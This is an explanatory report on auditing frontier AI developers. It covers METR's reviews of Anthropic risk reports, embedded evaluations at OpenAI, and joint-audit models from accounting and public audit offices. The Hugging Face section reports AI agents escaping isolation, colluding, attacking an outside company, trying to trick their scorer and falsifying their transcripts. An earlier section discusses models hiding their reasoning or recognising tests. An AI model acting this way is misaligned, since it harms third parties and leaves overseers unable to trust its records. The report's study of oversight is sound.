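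METR then sent Anthropic an assurance checklist of assumptions that METR expected its assessment to depend on. Anthropic had to say whether it could confirm each one, and why. METR had introduced the method with OpenAI that summer, during its evaluation of GPT-5.

Several of the assumptions concerned the model's written-out reasoning. If a developer penalizes a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may learn to leave them out and still act on them. Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure on the reasoning. METR had found no file that contradicted this, but it knew that the argument depended on the assumption, so it asked for details. Anthropic then investigated further, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

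Anthropic and METR continued to disagree about how much Opus 4's reasoning could reveal. Anthropic claimed that the model could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR mostly accepted this but doubted that hiding a bad goal had to be a complex task, since training might simply teach a model never to mention the goal. A model might also learn to recognize a test without writing anything about it, which would make good behavior in Anthropic's tests weaker evidence than the company supposed. METR also objected that Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of sabotaging safety research or corrupting later models' training data.

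An earlier version of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the published version listed three significant and nine minor. METR called an issue significant if it created real uncertainty about a claim without affecting the report's main conclusion. It found no critical issues, meaning ones likely to affect that conclusion, and agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. The drop in the counts slightly understates how much Anthropic fixed, because some of the issues in the published version were new.

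METR disclosed what it could not check. It wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's checklist answers, to find out whether their understanding matched, but had managed only one interview by publication. It noticed no substantial inconsistency, though a single volunteer is a weak test of a company's honesty. METR also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into its newer models. Anthropic reviewed METR's text before publication under a confidentiality agreement but made no changes.

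METR reviewed two more Anthropic documents in the first half of 2026. In March it examined a sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) describes the evidence as generally clear, with some places where more analysis would help. METR's May review, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), was harsher and found fault with Anthropic's staff survey.

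For its May review, METR used some confidential information that Anthropic had shared for an earlier review. The main benefit of returning to the same company is that the reviewer already knows some of the background and can ask about what has changed. METR's verdict was harsher in May, but the two reviews covered different claims and Anthropic's argument may have been weaker in the later one, so the verdict isn't proof that METR had become more skilled.

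This way of learning is awkward because, if a developer rewrites its report to meet a reviewer's objections, the reviewer ends up judging a text it helped improve. A few METR staff had commented informally on drafts of the 2025 report before the official review began. METR's published review covered only the final version, so readers had to rely on its summary of how many issues had gone away.

METR handled this better in 2026. In March it published separate reviews of the February 11 and March 3 versions of Anthropic's report, with an appendix on the differences between the reviews (METR, 2026). It did much the same in May, advising readers to use the review of the report as Anthropic first submitted it. Readers can therefore see what Anthropic produced unaided, which is better evidence of its own standards than a corrected version.

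### Three weeks inside OpenAI

A reviewer who works only from documents depends on the company's description of its systems, but evaluators have begun to work on the systems themselves. In early 2026 a METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic, testing the software that monitors the company's AI agents (models that carry out tasks with little supervision).

METR and Redwood Research tried a similar arrangement at OpenAI from July 21 to August 11, 2026. Each sent one researcher, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA. The two could examine internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff. OpenAI had them escorted on site and gave them devices that never left the premises. They found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system. OpenAI said it had fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

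OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what it had removed. The summary shows that two outsiders found real problems in three weeks, which is decent evidence of their competence, but it gives little indication of what they may have missed. The findings also became outdated quickly, because the researchers assessed the monitoring system as it stood on or before July 21 and OpenAI was expanding it while they worked.

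An evaluator who has seen the internal systems of several developers can recognize when one of them is doing something unusual or careless. But companies fear that embedded evaluators could also carry proprietary information to rivals, Reuters reported. Strict rules on devices and publication reduce that risk, but they also make it harder for evaluators to pass on what they have learned. The two researchers probably kept much of what they learned at OpenAI only in memory, so their organization could lose a good part of it if one of them took a job elsewhere.

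### Six days on the Hugging Face incident

While that pilot was under way, METR and Redwood took on another job at OpenAI. In July 2026 OpenAI had been running its agents on ExploitGym, a test of their ability to exploit flaws in software. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and some 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended and were looking for ways to trick the program that scored them.

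METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, who worked as a METR contractor, tried to reconstruct these events. They originally had two days on site, starting on the evening of July 29. OpenAI invited them back for two days on August 5 and another two on August 15.

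OpenAI first gave the investigators about 80 transcripts, each a record of one agent's actions and reasoning, and added about 200 after they asked for more. It had selected these transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators didn't know how much this selection left out, so they declined to draw confident conclusions in their first draft.

On their second visit, the investigators checked the transcripts by taking 100 random messages that the agents had sent one another and trying to find each author. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of those. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then supplied a much fuller set of transcripts, bringing the total to about 1,300. When the investigators repeated their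 check on this set, they linked 99 of 100 messages to an agent whose transcript they had.

The check changed the findings in the investigators' earlier drafts. On the third visit they learned that some agents had falsified small parts of their own transcripts, and they estimated that about 7% of the transcripts contained such falsifications. A team without the skill to test its own evidence might have treated the first 285 transcripts as complete evidence. The investigators' competence also gained them more access, because they could show OpenAI exactly how incomplete its selection was.

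The investigators still had less access than METR thought such an investigation required. Shortly before the first visit, METR had published a list of what outside investigators would need. According to The Decoder, the list included the ability to run every model involved, complete transcripts, interviews with staff, and searches of the training data. The investigators spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers and eventually had nearly complete transcripts. They could not run the main model behind the attack, which OpenAI had deactivated, and their scope did not include how training had produced the behavior.

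OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had asked them to add. The agreement excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked and whether its own investigation was sound. The investigators published on August 26, the same day as OpenAI, without having seen OpenAI's report. Their work was therefore incomplete as an audit, though it gave readers a separate account to compare with OpenAI's.

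### What AI agents did for the investigators

The three investigators could not have read all this material themselves in six days. Many of the transcripts ran to several million tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Even at an average of one million tokens each, a person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 30 working years to read them all. The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI.

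How far they could trust the results depended on the task.

| Work given to AI agents | How a person could check it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating when each action took place | Hide a known time and see whether the method recovers it | Half of about 139,000 estimates were within roughly 12 seconds, but the worst was about nine hours off |
| Finding who wrote each of 100 messages | Open the transcript at the place the agent identified | Agents found the exact action for 93 messages and a likely or certain author for six more |
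| Searching every transcript for falsified records | Compare the results with cases already known | Agents found at least 96 cases but missed several others |
| Explaining what an agent had done and why | Read long stretches of the transcript | Some summaries left out plain deception |

The time estimates are the best case for AI assistance because the investigators knew thousands of correct answers, so they could measure the error and say where the method was unreliable. They had no such answers for summaries of behavior. One analysis agent described how an agent under investigation had submitted malicious code with a harmless-looking label, but did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked another analysis agent to look again, it suggested that the first might have made the behavior sound too concerning.

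The investigators also reported plainer mistakes. An analysis agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Greenblatt later wrote that the agents' output was "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", as Mother Jones reported.

GPT-5.6 Sol also had a conflict of interest, which better accuracy would not have solved. It was one of the models under investigation, accounting for about 5% of the agents in the attack, and a human audit team would not normally ask someone so close to a suspect to summarize the evidence. The investigators noticed no case of it lying to them, but they were not confident that they would have caught a lie. They also worried that reading about agents colluding might make it more inclined to collude.

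The agents extended the investigators' competence. The investigators say they could not have done a similar investigation in the time they had without AI, and they produced findings that anyone with the transcripts could dispute in detail. They already knew what a sound analysis would look like, so they could design checks and sometimes recognize a bad result. They also believed that a reasonable human researcher with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the agents' errors. On that view, the agents compensated for the investigators' limited time but did not substitute for their judgment.

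An auditor who lacked that judgment could have used the same agents to produce something that looked just as thorough. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. Even these investigators did not have time to read and use much of the output of some searches, including one on agents evading security checks. They admitted that they had to defer substantially to the agents. A less experienced team would have deferred more and might not have recognized this as a limitation worth reporting.

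In a study of AI agents inside AI companies in early 2026, METR found that the agents did well on software projects where progress was easy to verify, but were much weaker where the work called for strategic judgment or for working out what an adversary might do. An auditor looking for deliberate concealment needs both abilities, which is another reason for caution. More capable models may narrow the gap, but only a controlled test with known errors would show by how much.

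A sensible rule for now would be to let agents search widely and have a person confirm any finding that the conclusion depends on. This helps with false alarms but not with flaws the agents overlook, since nobody opens a transcript the agents didn't flag. To estimate what the agents missed, people would also need to read a random sample of the transcripts marked as clear. The investigators read some random passages, but the transcripts were so long and hard to interpret without context that they could cover only a tiny part of them.

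### Few people and few clients

The organizations that do this work are small compared with the task. METR depends on donors and was seeking about $5 million for each of its workstreams in 2026. In six days at OpenAI, it used free credits worth about 8% of the amount it sought for one workstream, so it could hardly have afforded the investigation without OpenAI's help.

Staff are even scarcer. The pilot at OpenAI took two people about three weeks, or six person-weeks. In November 2026 Apollo Research announced a larger project there, on terms that still limit what its staff can see. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its people will spend four months inside OpenAI, or about 100 person-weeks. They will study only whether models try to undermine the methods that developers use to align and control them. Keeping a team that size at four developers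 all year would take 24 such specialists, none of whom would study biological weapons or the theft of model weights.

Apollo is well suited to the job because it has already done research with OpenAI, including stress-testing methods for preventing models from scheming. This also means that Apollo will be judging a company it has worked with.

Working with few clients can narrow what an evaluator knows. Someone who has reviewed three Anthropic reports may come to treat Anthropic's way of arguing as normal and stop noticing what it leaves out. METR reduced this risk by assessing Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in a single exercise that began in February 2026. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the companies each gave METR access to their most capable internal models and a wide range of confidential information. The exercise let METR compare four companies'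 practices, but it covered only the danger from misaligned agents inside the companies, so it would not have taught anyone to judge a test of laboratory skills.

Having few clients also gives each client more influence over an evaluator. The investigators of the Hugging Face incident knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after the next serious incident. They said this had affected judgment calls in drafting, editing and redaction, though they stood by their conclusions. An evaluator that upset one of the four companies could lose a quarter of the places where its staff can learn how frontier developers work.

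## Joint audits that pair outside specialists with local staff

The specialists who can test an advanced AI model work for a few small organizations, but people need to check developers' claims in every country where the models are sold. One way to make the specialists' time go further is to have them audit alongside local staff from a national audit office, an accounting firm or a company's own audit department, for example. Local staff know the laws and institutions, and they stay after the specialists leave. How much the pairing helps depends on who does which work and who is responsible for the result.

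### Four ways to share an audit

*Joint Audit Engagements* (2024), a guide from South Africa's audit regulator, IRBA, defines a joint audit as one in which two or more separate firms do the audit together, take collective responsibility for it and sign a single opinion. Each firm is also responsible for the other's work. If the specialists make a mistake in a biology test, the local firm that signed with them is responsible too, even if biology wasn't part of its job.

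Public audit offices use the term in much the same way. *Bendri AAI auditai* (2019), the Lithuanian edition of a guide from their international organization, INTOSAI, describes a joint audit as the work of one team from several offices, which share the main decisions and usually write one report. The Dutch and Belgian offices worked this way in 2007 and 2008, when they examined how their countries review the quality of higher education. Five years later they checked whether anyone had followed their recommendations.

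In a parallel audit, by contrast, separate teams ask similar questions at about the same time, and each reports to its own authorities. The teams may share a method, as twelve European audit offices did between 2006 and 2009 when they assessed programs that help disabled people into work. Readers can then compare countries, but no team has to check another's work, so a team that uses the shared method badly may never find out. INTOSAI also describes a hybrid, the coordinated audit, which is either a joint audit with separate reports or a parallel audit with a common report in addition to the national ones.

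An auditor can also hire a specialist and remain solely responsible for the opinion. For financial audits, International Standard on Auditing (ISA) 620 requires the auditor to judge whether the expert is competent and objective, and whether the expert's assumptions and findings are reasonable. An accounting firm that hires an evaluator to test a model would therefore have to judge work that it could not do itself. An auditor that subcontracts to another audit firm also remains solely responsible, since, as IRBA explains, the subcontractor issues no opinion of its own.

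Audits of corporate groups, which come under ISA 600, resemble joint audits, but one auditor takes charge of the whole group's accounts and directs the others, who examine its subsidiaries. In *Effects of and experiences with joint audit*, a study for the Dutch finance ministry, Dijkgraaf, Hoogstins and Maasland (2021) contrast this hierarchy with a joint audit, where the firms agree on the approach as equals. An evaluator that tested a developer's models in six countries through six local partners would probably be closer to running a group audit.

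In co-sourcing, the audited company's internal audit department plans the work and reports to the board, but brings in outside specialists for the parts it can't do well.

| Arrangement | Who does the work | Who answers for the conclusion | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint audit | Two or more bodies under one plan | All of them, in one report | Each may rely too much on the other |
| Parallel audit | Separate teams, each on its own case | Each body, for its own report | Nobody has to catch another team's mistakes |
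| Hired specialist | The auditor, with an expert for some parts | The auditor alone | The auditor may be unable to judge the expert's work |
| Co-sourcing | A company's internal auditors and outside specialists | The internal audit department | The company controls what the specialists see and what the public learns |

The term "joint audit" doesn't have the same meaning everywhere. *Joint audit*, a glossary entry from the EU's railway agency (ERA), quotes the ISO 9000 vocabulary for management systems, which requires only that two or more auditing organizations audit one organization. Under that definition, a developer could truthfully announce a joint audit in which neither auditor had read the other's work. A reader should check who signed the audit report and whether it states what each auditor is responsible for.

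### How a joint audit works

IRBA points out that international auditing standards treat joint auditors as one auditor and don't cover how the firms should deal with each other. Countries that rely on joint audits have had to work this out themselves. France has required joint audits at some companies for decades, and its professional standard, CNCC's *NEP-100. Audit des comptes réalisé par plusieurs commissaires aux comptes* (2023), sets out a procedure that would carry over fairly well to AI.

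Suppose a developer claims that its chatbot refuses to help plan violent crimes as reliably in one country's main language as in English. The country's audit office and a foreign evaluator agree to check the claim together.

The audit office and the evaluator should begin by checking each other. IRBA expects each joint auditor to satisfy itself, before accepting the work, that the other has adequate quality controls. To do this, it might ask to see the other's latest inspection report. Each must also be free of conflicts of interest. The audit office would want to know whether the evaluator had ever tested this chatbot for the developer, and the evaluator whether the government was about to buy it.

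The two then study the developer separately. Under the French standard, each auditor independently assesses the risks and estimates how large an error must be to matter. They then compare notes and agree on a plan. This order is valuable when one side has much more technical prestige. If the evaluator presented its plan first, the local staff might never mention that people in their country mostly use the chatbot through a messaging app, which the evaluator had not thought of testing.

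Agreeing on criteria is harder for AI than for accounts, because accounting standards don't define a safe refusal. The two bodies would have to settle which requests count as help with a crime, how large a gap between the languages would disprove the claim, and which version of the chatbot they are judging. They should write down these decisions before they see any results. INTOSAI recommends a formal agreement, with a template and a checklist of points to settle. It also advises that the committee supervising a joint audit consist of people with authority to decide for their organizations. Without that authority, the committee would have to refer every dispute to both head offices.

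In a joint audit, the outside evaluator brings methods for drawing out a model's abilities, experience of how tests can give misleading results, and software for running thousands of tests. The local staff know which laws apply, how people in the country phrase a threat, which agencies hold records of real cases, and whom to call if the developer's local office stops responding. INTOSAI reports that after the Indian Ocean tsunami, donor countries wanted to know how their money had been used, and found it more effective to have auditors from the affected countries do the work because they better understood the victims' situation. A foreign audit office also usually can't audit abroad without the host country's consent.

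French joint auditors must keep the division of work balanced, both in hours and in staff experience. Dijkgraaf and colleagues report that the regulator presumes a split of up to 60–40 is balanced and treats 90–10 as always unacceptable. It aims to stop one firm from doing everything while the other only signs. Hours would be a poor measure of balance in AI audits, because local staff could account for most of them by translating prompts and still leave every important judgment to the evaluator.

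Each auditor then reviews the other's work. *Le co-commissariat aux comptes* (2022), an explanation by France's audit regulator, H3C, describes this cross-review as a way for auditors to decide whether to adopt conclusions from checks they did not do themselves. The reviewer asks whether the other auditor did the agreed work, gathered enough evidence, and drew conclusions that follow from it. If not, the reviewer can call for more work.

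Cross-review is the step most likely to fail when the two sides have different skills. A local auditor who can't tell whether the evaluator elicited the model's full ability can still reread a sample of the model's answers in the original language and find that the automated grader scored sarcasm as a refusal. The evaluator can ask how the audit office chose which officials to interview, even without being able to judge whether they were the right ones. Each side needs to learn enough about the other's work to make such checks, so the plan should set aside time for teaching. If the local staff only confirm that the evaluator's file is complete, the audit relies on the evaluator's technical opinion alone.

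The auditors don't have to agree. In France they normally issue one report with one conclusion, but if they disagree, each states its own opinion in the report and gives reasons. For a safety claim, separate opinions could be more informative than a compromise. For example, the evaluator might find the refusal rates equal, while the audit office objects that the translated prompts don't resemble what a local criminal would write.

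Once the outside specialists and the local staff have both signed, each group keeps a file that explains the approach, the evidence and the exchanges between them. If the local staff are to do the next audit with less help, their file should also include working test software, the prompts and scoring rules, examples of answers that were hard to grade, and an account of what went wrong.

### What two auditors can find together

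Two auditors can find more flaws when both check every file than when they divide the files between them. Suppose each auditor finds a given flaw half the time. If both check everything and work independently, both miss the flaw a quarter of the time (0.5 × 0.5), so together they find it 75% of the time. If they split the files at random and don't review each other's work, only one of them sees the flaw, and the chance of finding it is 50%, the same as for one auditor.

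Sharing the job could make each auditor less careful. If both check everything but each one's chance of finding the flaw falls to 30%, together they miss it 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7) and find it 51% of the time. A single careful auditor finds it 50% of the time, so the second auditor adds one percentage point. If each one's chance fell below about 29%, the pair would do worse than a single careful auditor.

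Cross-review falls between these cases. If the auditors split the files and each then notices one in five of the flaws the other missed, together they find 60% of all the flaws. That is less than 75%, but reviewing a file takes much less time than auditing it again.

Pairing outside specialists with local staff is useful because their skills differ. Suppose half the flaws are technical and half concern local law or language. The specialists find 80% of the technical flaws and 20% of the local ones, and the local staff do the reverse. Either team alone would find half of all flaws. If both check everything independently, they find 84%. If each checks only the subject it knows, they find 80% with about half the work. Dividing the work is therefore more efficient than duplicating it, provided the auditors know in advance which subject a flaw belongs to. Some flaws belong to both, such as a test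 prompt whose translation is too polite to trigger the filter, and each team may assume the other is checking for them.

All these numbers are invented, and they depend on the two auditors making independent mistakes. If both learned from the same handbook and overlook the same problems, the second auditor won't catch what the first missed.

### The evidence from company accounts

France has required some companies to have two auditors since 1966, and in 1984 extended the rule to all companies that prepare consolidated accounts. Lawmakers wanted better financial information and hoped two auditors would be harder for managers to win over. Denmark had a similar rule for listed companies from 1930 until 2005. According to IFAC's *Joint Audit The Bottom Line*, a briefing from the accounting profession's global body, Danish legislation called the rule an "unnecessary financial burden on companies",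 and by 2015 none of the country's 100 largest listed companies still used joint audits.

The Danish reform allowed researchers to compare audits before and after it. Dijkgraaf and colleagues describe a study by Lesage and others of listed Danish companies from 2002 to 2010, which found no association between joint audits and audit quality. Holm and Thinggaard compared single and joint audits in the years just after the reform and also found no difference. Most of the finance directors they surveyed thought one large firm did as good a job as two. Another study found no sign that French audits were better than Italian or British ones.

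Dijkgraaf and colleagues conclude that the vast majority of empirical studies find no effect of joint audits on audit quality. They count two exceptions. One covered Sweden, where joint audits were voluntary, so the companies that chose them may have been more careful to begin with. The other covered only 32 Egyptian companies.

Deng, Lu and colleagues (2014), in *Do Joint Audits Improve or Impair Audit Quality?*, model a joint audit by one big firm and one small firm, and show that the firms may free-ride on each other and gather less precise evidence than a single auditor would. In a hypothetical case, an extra week of checking costs $10,000 and cuts the expected loss from a missed error by $15,000. An auditor working alone would do the extra week. Two auditors who share the loss equally would each save only $7,500, so neither has a reason to pay for the week alone.

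Hoos and others found similar evidence in an experiment that asked senior auditors and partners at a large Dutch firm to judge whether a company could stay in business. Some expected a review inside their own firm, some were working in a joint audit, and some expected no review. According to Dijkgraaf and colleagues, the three groups considered the same number of facts and took about the same time, but those expecting an internal review were the most skeptical and those in the joint audit the least. The researchers suggested that shared responsibility had made the consequences of a mistake feel smaller.

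A balanced division may not help, either. Haak and others found that more evenly divided joint audits had lower quality, perhaps because of free-riding or because coordination is harder between equals. This finding weighs against the French rule, though a regulator might accept some loss of quality to prevent one firm from signing work it hasn't read.

The evidence on cost is more consistent. Most studies find that joint audits cost the client more, although some find no difference. IFAC compared audit fees as a share of revenue at large French and British companies in 2017 and found them 10% to 28% higher in France, except among the very largest. Other differences between the two countries could explain part of that gap. H3C replies that the auditors don't duplicate each other's work and that any extra cost must be weighed against the errors and frauds that a second auditor prevents. But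 Dijkgraaf and colleagues report that H3C had made no empirical study of quality or fees.

These results are a reason not to assume that a second auditor makes an AI audit better, but they can't show whether specialists and local staff would do better together. Most of the studies measure quality indirectly, often through abnormal accruals, the part of a company's reported profit that rests on accounting estimates and looks unusual for its circumstances. Abnormal accruals can be a sign that managers have manipulated the figures, but they don't measure how many errors the auditors missed. The firms in these studies also had broadly the same training, so a second firm adds less than a Swahili speaker would add to a team of engineers who can't read a model's answers in that language.

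The theory that joint auditors may leave work to each other also applies here. Local staff who can't follow the technical work have a better excuse than an accounting firm for leaving it to their partner, and the specialists have the same excuse for leaving the legal work to local staff. Requiring each side to personally explain the other's main finding to the committee that supervises the audit would be an easy way to expose this reliance.

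### Co-sourcing at AI companies

The local staff may also be the developer's own internal auditors. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to make their board, or an equivalent body, responsible for obtaining assurance that their risk management is adequate, but lets them choose who does the checking. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) compares three options: an in-house team, a fully outsourced one, and co-sourcing.

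An in-house team knows how the company works and can see sensitive material without sending it anywhere, but outsiders may doubt its independence. An outsourced team has mature methods and looks more independent, but it knows less about the systems and needs the company to share secrets externally. Gomez and colleagues favour an internal chief of audit who reports to the board and calls in specialists as needed. The specialists would matter most for checks on the models themselves, since ordinary IT auditing skills transfer well to access controls and logging, and governance checks rely mostly on interviews and documents.

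The specialists should not work in isolation, because a company can look well governed on paper while its technical protections fail. Gomez and colleagues cite the credit agency Equifax, which had documented risk registers and incident policies in 2017 but left known vulnerabilities unpatched until attackers exploited them.

They rate co-sourcing as the option with the least risk to expertise, and rate its risk to independence as low as that of full outsourcing. The second rating seems generous, because the company pays the specialists, its own staff write the report, and nobody has to publish it. One proposed safeguard for secrets would also weaken the specialists' contribution, since only the internal auditors would see the most sensitive evidence and the specialists would rely on validated answers to their questions. When METR worked from such answers at Anthropic, one assurance it received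 did not hold up once it asked for details, and less persistent specialists might have accepted it.

Gomez and colleagues give METR's review as an example of co-sourcing, but METR published its conclusions under its own name, which makes the work closer to a separate outside review. Their paper is a proposal. In December 2025, they saw little evidence that outside assurance yet covered AI companies' governance or compliance with their own safety frameworks.

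### What has happened with AI so far

Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that frontier AI auditing in the full sense did not yet exist, so no developer's safety documentation had received a full joint audit by then. It is unclear whether anyone has completed one since. The METR and Redwood pilot at OpenAI came fairly close, with two organizations and a shared report, but it covered one internal monitoring system, and both organizations were outside technical specialists.

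Governments have more experience testing models together. An international network of government AI institutes ran joint testing exercises in November 2024, February 2025 and later in 2025. Singapore's institute led the second, with participants from Japan, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. They tested two open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, in ten languages, including English, Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili. The teams translated more than 6,000 prompts on subjects such as privacy, violent crime and attempts to get around the safeguards. Both people and an AI model graded the answers.

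The safeguards worked better in some languages than in others, and the size of the gap depended on the type of harm. The AI grader's reliability also varied by language, which is a more awkward result for auditors because a team that trusted the grader everywhere would have confused differences in the grading with differences between the models' answers. The participants concluded that such tests need translations that fit the local culture, clearer instructions for human graders, and stricter checks on the AI grader. A central team of engineers would have had trouble learning any of this without people who spoke the languages.

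In the third exercise, the institutes tested AI agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led on cybersecurity. The participants were more interested in how to run such tests than in how the models scored. This makes the exercises good training, but they are rather different from audits because the institutes had no developer's claim to accept or reject and did not have to agree on a verdict that a company might dispute.

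### Whether the skills stay

Organizations that run shared audits often present them as training. PASAI, the association of Pacific audit offices, claims in its *Regional Co-operative Performance Audit Reports* that working together under international experts raises its members' capacity. OLACEFS, its Latin American counterpart, treats coordinated audits as an opportunity for learning in its *Coordinated Audits Manual* (2020). Both associations have an interest in presenting the audits this way. IDI, which supports audit offices in developing countries, builds quality reviews into the cooperative audits it helps with. These reviews are better evidence than the associations' own claims, but they cover audits done with help. Finding out whether local staff kept the skills would require reviewing the next audit they did on their own.

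In France, smaller accounting firms have long worked beside larger ones. H3C argues that mid-sized firms gradually gain access to big clients this way, starting with important subsidiaries and drawing on their larger partner's expertise. The market figures give this only modest support. Dijkgraaf and colleagues report that the joint audit rule probably kept Mazars as a major competitor, but the number of main firms still fell from eight to five between 1997 and 2003. In Denmark, the largest four firms gained market share once companies no longer had to hire a second auditor. Market share doesn't measure skill, but auditors who lose work also lose the practice that comes with it.

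Audit offices that take up AI will also lose staff, and those who learned most will have the best offers from AI companies. If five staff work through a joint audit with specialists, and a quarter of those remaining leave each year, about two will be left after three years.

What local staff learn from specialists in a joint audit goes out of date. A firm that learned to audit inventories in 2005 can still do it, but a test of an AI model may be useless once newer models pass it easily or learn to recognize it. Local staff who were taught only how to run the test could keep running it correctly long after it stopped being informative. They also need to know why the specialists chose it and which results would show that it no longer works.

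Repeating the audit with the roles reversed would help with both problems. In the first audit, local staff could rerun a few of the specialists' tests under supervision. In the second, they could design and run the tests themselves, and the specialists would do the cross-review. The French rules require joint auditors to rotate their tasks during an appointment, which usually lasts six years. The two firms' terms usually end at different times, so one firm knows the client when the other is replaced. The British bank Monzo went further. According to Gomez and colleagues, it outsourced its internal audit completely in 2018, then moved to co-sourcing, and by 2024 did most of the work in-house. But banks can recruit from a large pool of trained auditors, and no such pool exists for AI. An audit office that can't pay for a second joint audit may do better to hire specialists for particular tests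 and keep its own people on records, interviews and law, where what they learn will stay useful longer.

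## Supreme audit institutions

A supreme audit institution is a country's highest public audit office, which audits the government and usually reports to parliament. Examples are the UK's National Audit Office, the US Government Accountability Office and the Netherlands Court of Audit. These offices could act as local partners in a joint audit, and they have legal powers that METR and Apollo Research lack. Some have audited algorithms since about 2020, and their published work gives a fair idea of what they do well.

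### What they can and can't audit

The Netherlands Court of Audit examines every ministry's management and policy results each year, as well as its spending (*Speech Ewout Irrgang, Vice-President Netherlands Court of Audit, on conference Better Algorithms*, 2021). The court can therefore check whether a ministry's software works and whether anyone at the ministry would notice if it stopped working.

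The 2007 Mexico Declaration of INTOSAI, the international organization of supreme audit institutions, sets out what these offices need. The head of the office should have secure tenure and legal immunity for official acts. Auditors should have unrestricted access to the information they need and decide for themselves what to report and when to publish it. The declaration isn't law, and national rules vary. In the UK, the head of the National Audit Office serves a single ten-year term, and removing that person early takes a vote of both Houses of Parliament. Someone with that protection can publish unfavorable findings about a minister without worrying, as AI evaluators must, about being invited back.

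A supreme audit institution's mandate normally covers public bodies and public money, which leaves out private AI developers. The UK's National Audit Office, for example, has no general right to demand the raw results behind OpenAI's system cards. A government contract gives auditors only a little more access. If a ministry buys a chatbot, auditors can examine how the ministry chose it, what evidence of safety it asked for, and whether the contract lets the ministry check the supplier's claims. Some countries also let auditors see a contractor's records, but usually only those about the public work. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Understanding algorithms* (2021) warns that external suppliers often own the data and mechanisms of the algorithms they sell to government, and may want to protect them.

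Audit offices can do more about safety documentation by auditing the public bodies that read it. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation both belong to government departments, so their national audit offices can examine them. Auditors could ask which of a developer's claims the body had tested, how many of its staff could recognize weak elicitation, and what happened after it reported a flaw. They could discover that the body had accepted a poor argument only if someone on the audit team was able to recognize the argument as poor.

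### The white paper of five audit offices

In 2020 the audit offices of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the UK published a white paper on auditing machine-learning algorithms. According to a summary by Germany's Bundesrechnungshof, *White Paper on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, the five offices drew on their audits of ordinary software projects, pilot audits of AI, and scientific research.

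The core of the white paper is an audit catalogue, which suggests topics to examine, the risks behind them and ways to test for them. A spreadsheet helps auditors turn the catalogue into a questionnaire for a particular audit. According to the abstract in the AI Standards Hub's *Auditing machine learning algorithms*, the paper is for auditors with some knowledge of quantitative methods and does not assume expert knowledge of machine learning.

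Many of the risks come from how an organization manages the work. The National Audit Office explains that developers often concentrate on improving a numerical score and neglect fairness, transparency or compliance with the law. The officials who will use the model may not tell the developers what they need. A public body that depends on outside consultants may take on a model it can't maintain.

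An auditor can find such problems without being able to build a model. In *Auditing Machine Learning Algorithms*, Beckstrom, the chief data scientist at the Norwegian office's innovation lab, compares part of the work to any audit of project management. Beckstrom suggests asking whether the agency had a clear goal and who will look after the model once the consultants leave. Tests of the model itself take more skill. They include reproducing the agency's results from its documentation, comparing the chosen model with alternatives, and checking whether the model treats different groups of people similarly.

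One risk in Beckstrom's catalogue is that an agency uses the same data to build a model and to check it. The model will then look more accurate than it is, because it was trained on the answers. Suppose a benefits agency claims that its model correctly sorts 90% of applications into valid and invalid. The auditor compares the agency's 1,000 test cases with the training data and discovers that 600 appear in both. The model is right on 98% of those 600 but only 78% of the other 400, which gives the agency's 90% overall. The auditor therefore finds that the agency should expect about 22 mistakes in every 100 new applications, more than twice as many as its claim implied.

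These numbers are invented, but an auditor who knows some statistics could do the whole test if the agency had kept both lists. Without the lists, the auditor would need new cases with known answers and someone able to run the model on them.

The white paper's assumption about skill is a little optimistic. The National Audit Office itself expects auditors to understand the high-level principles of machine learning, common coding languages and the basics of cloud services, and to be able to use suitable software. An accountant who has taken a statistics course would meet the requirement in the abstract but not this longer list. Beckstrom's remedy is for the agency to have thorough documentation and staff who understand the model. But the agencies with the worst models will probably have the thinnest documentation, so their auditors will need the most skill and get the least help.

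The five offices and their Brazilian counterpart have produced a newer catalogue. According to the National Audit Office's *AI auditing tool*, it covers an AI system from governance and data, through pre-release testing, to changes and monitoring in live use, with a checklist for each stage. One stated purpose is to help public bodies avoid surprises at audit. A body that sees the questions in advance may fix problems early, but it could also just prepare a document for every checklist item.

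### Nine algorithms in the Netherlands

The Dutch office also built a framework of its own, because nobody had yet combined the existing standards into a practical tool for auditing algorithms. Its framework looks at an algorithm from five perspectives:

- governance and accountability
- the model and its data
- privacy
- IT general controls, which are ordinary protections such as limits on who can log in and change the code
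- ethics, which runs through the other four

For each perspective, the framework links risks to the questions that auditors should ask.

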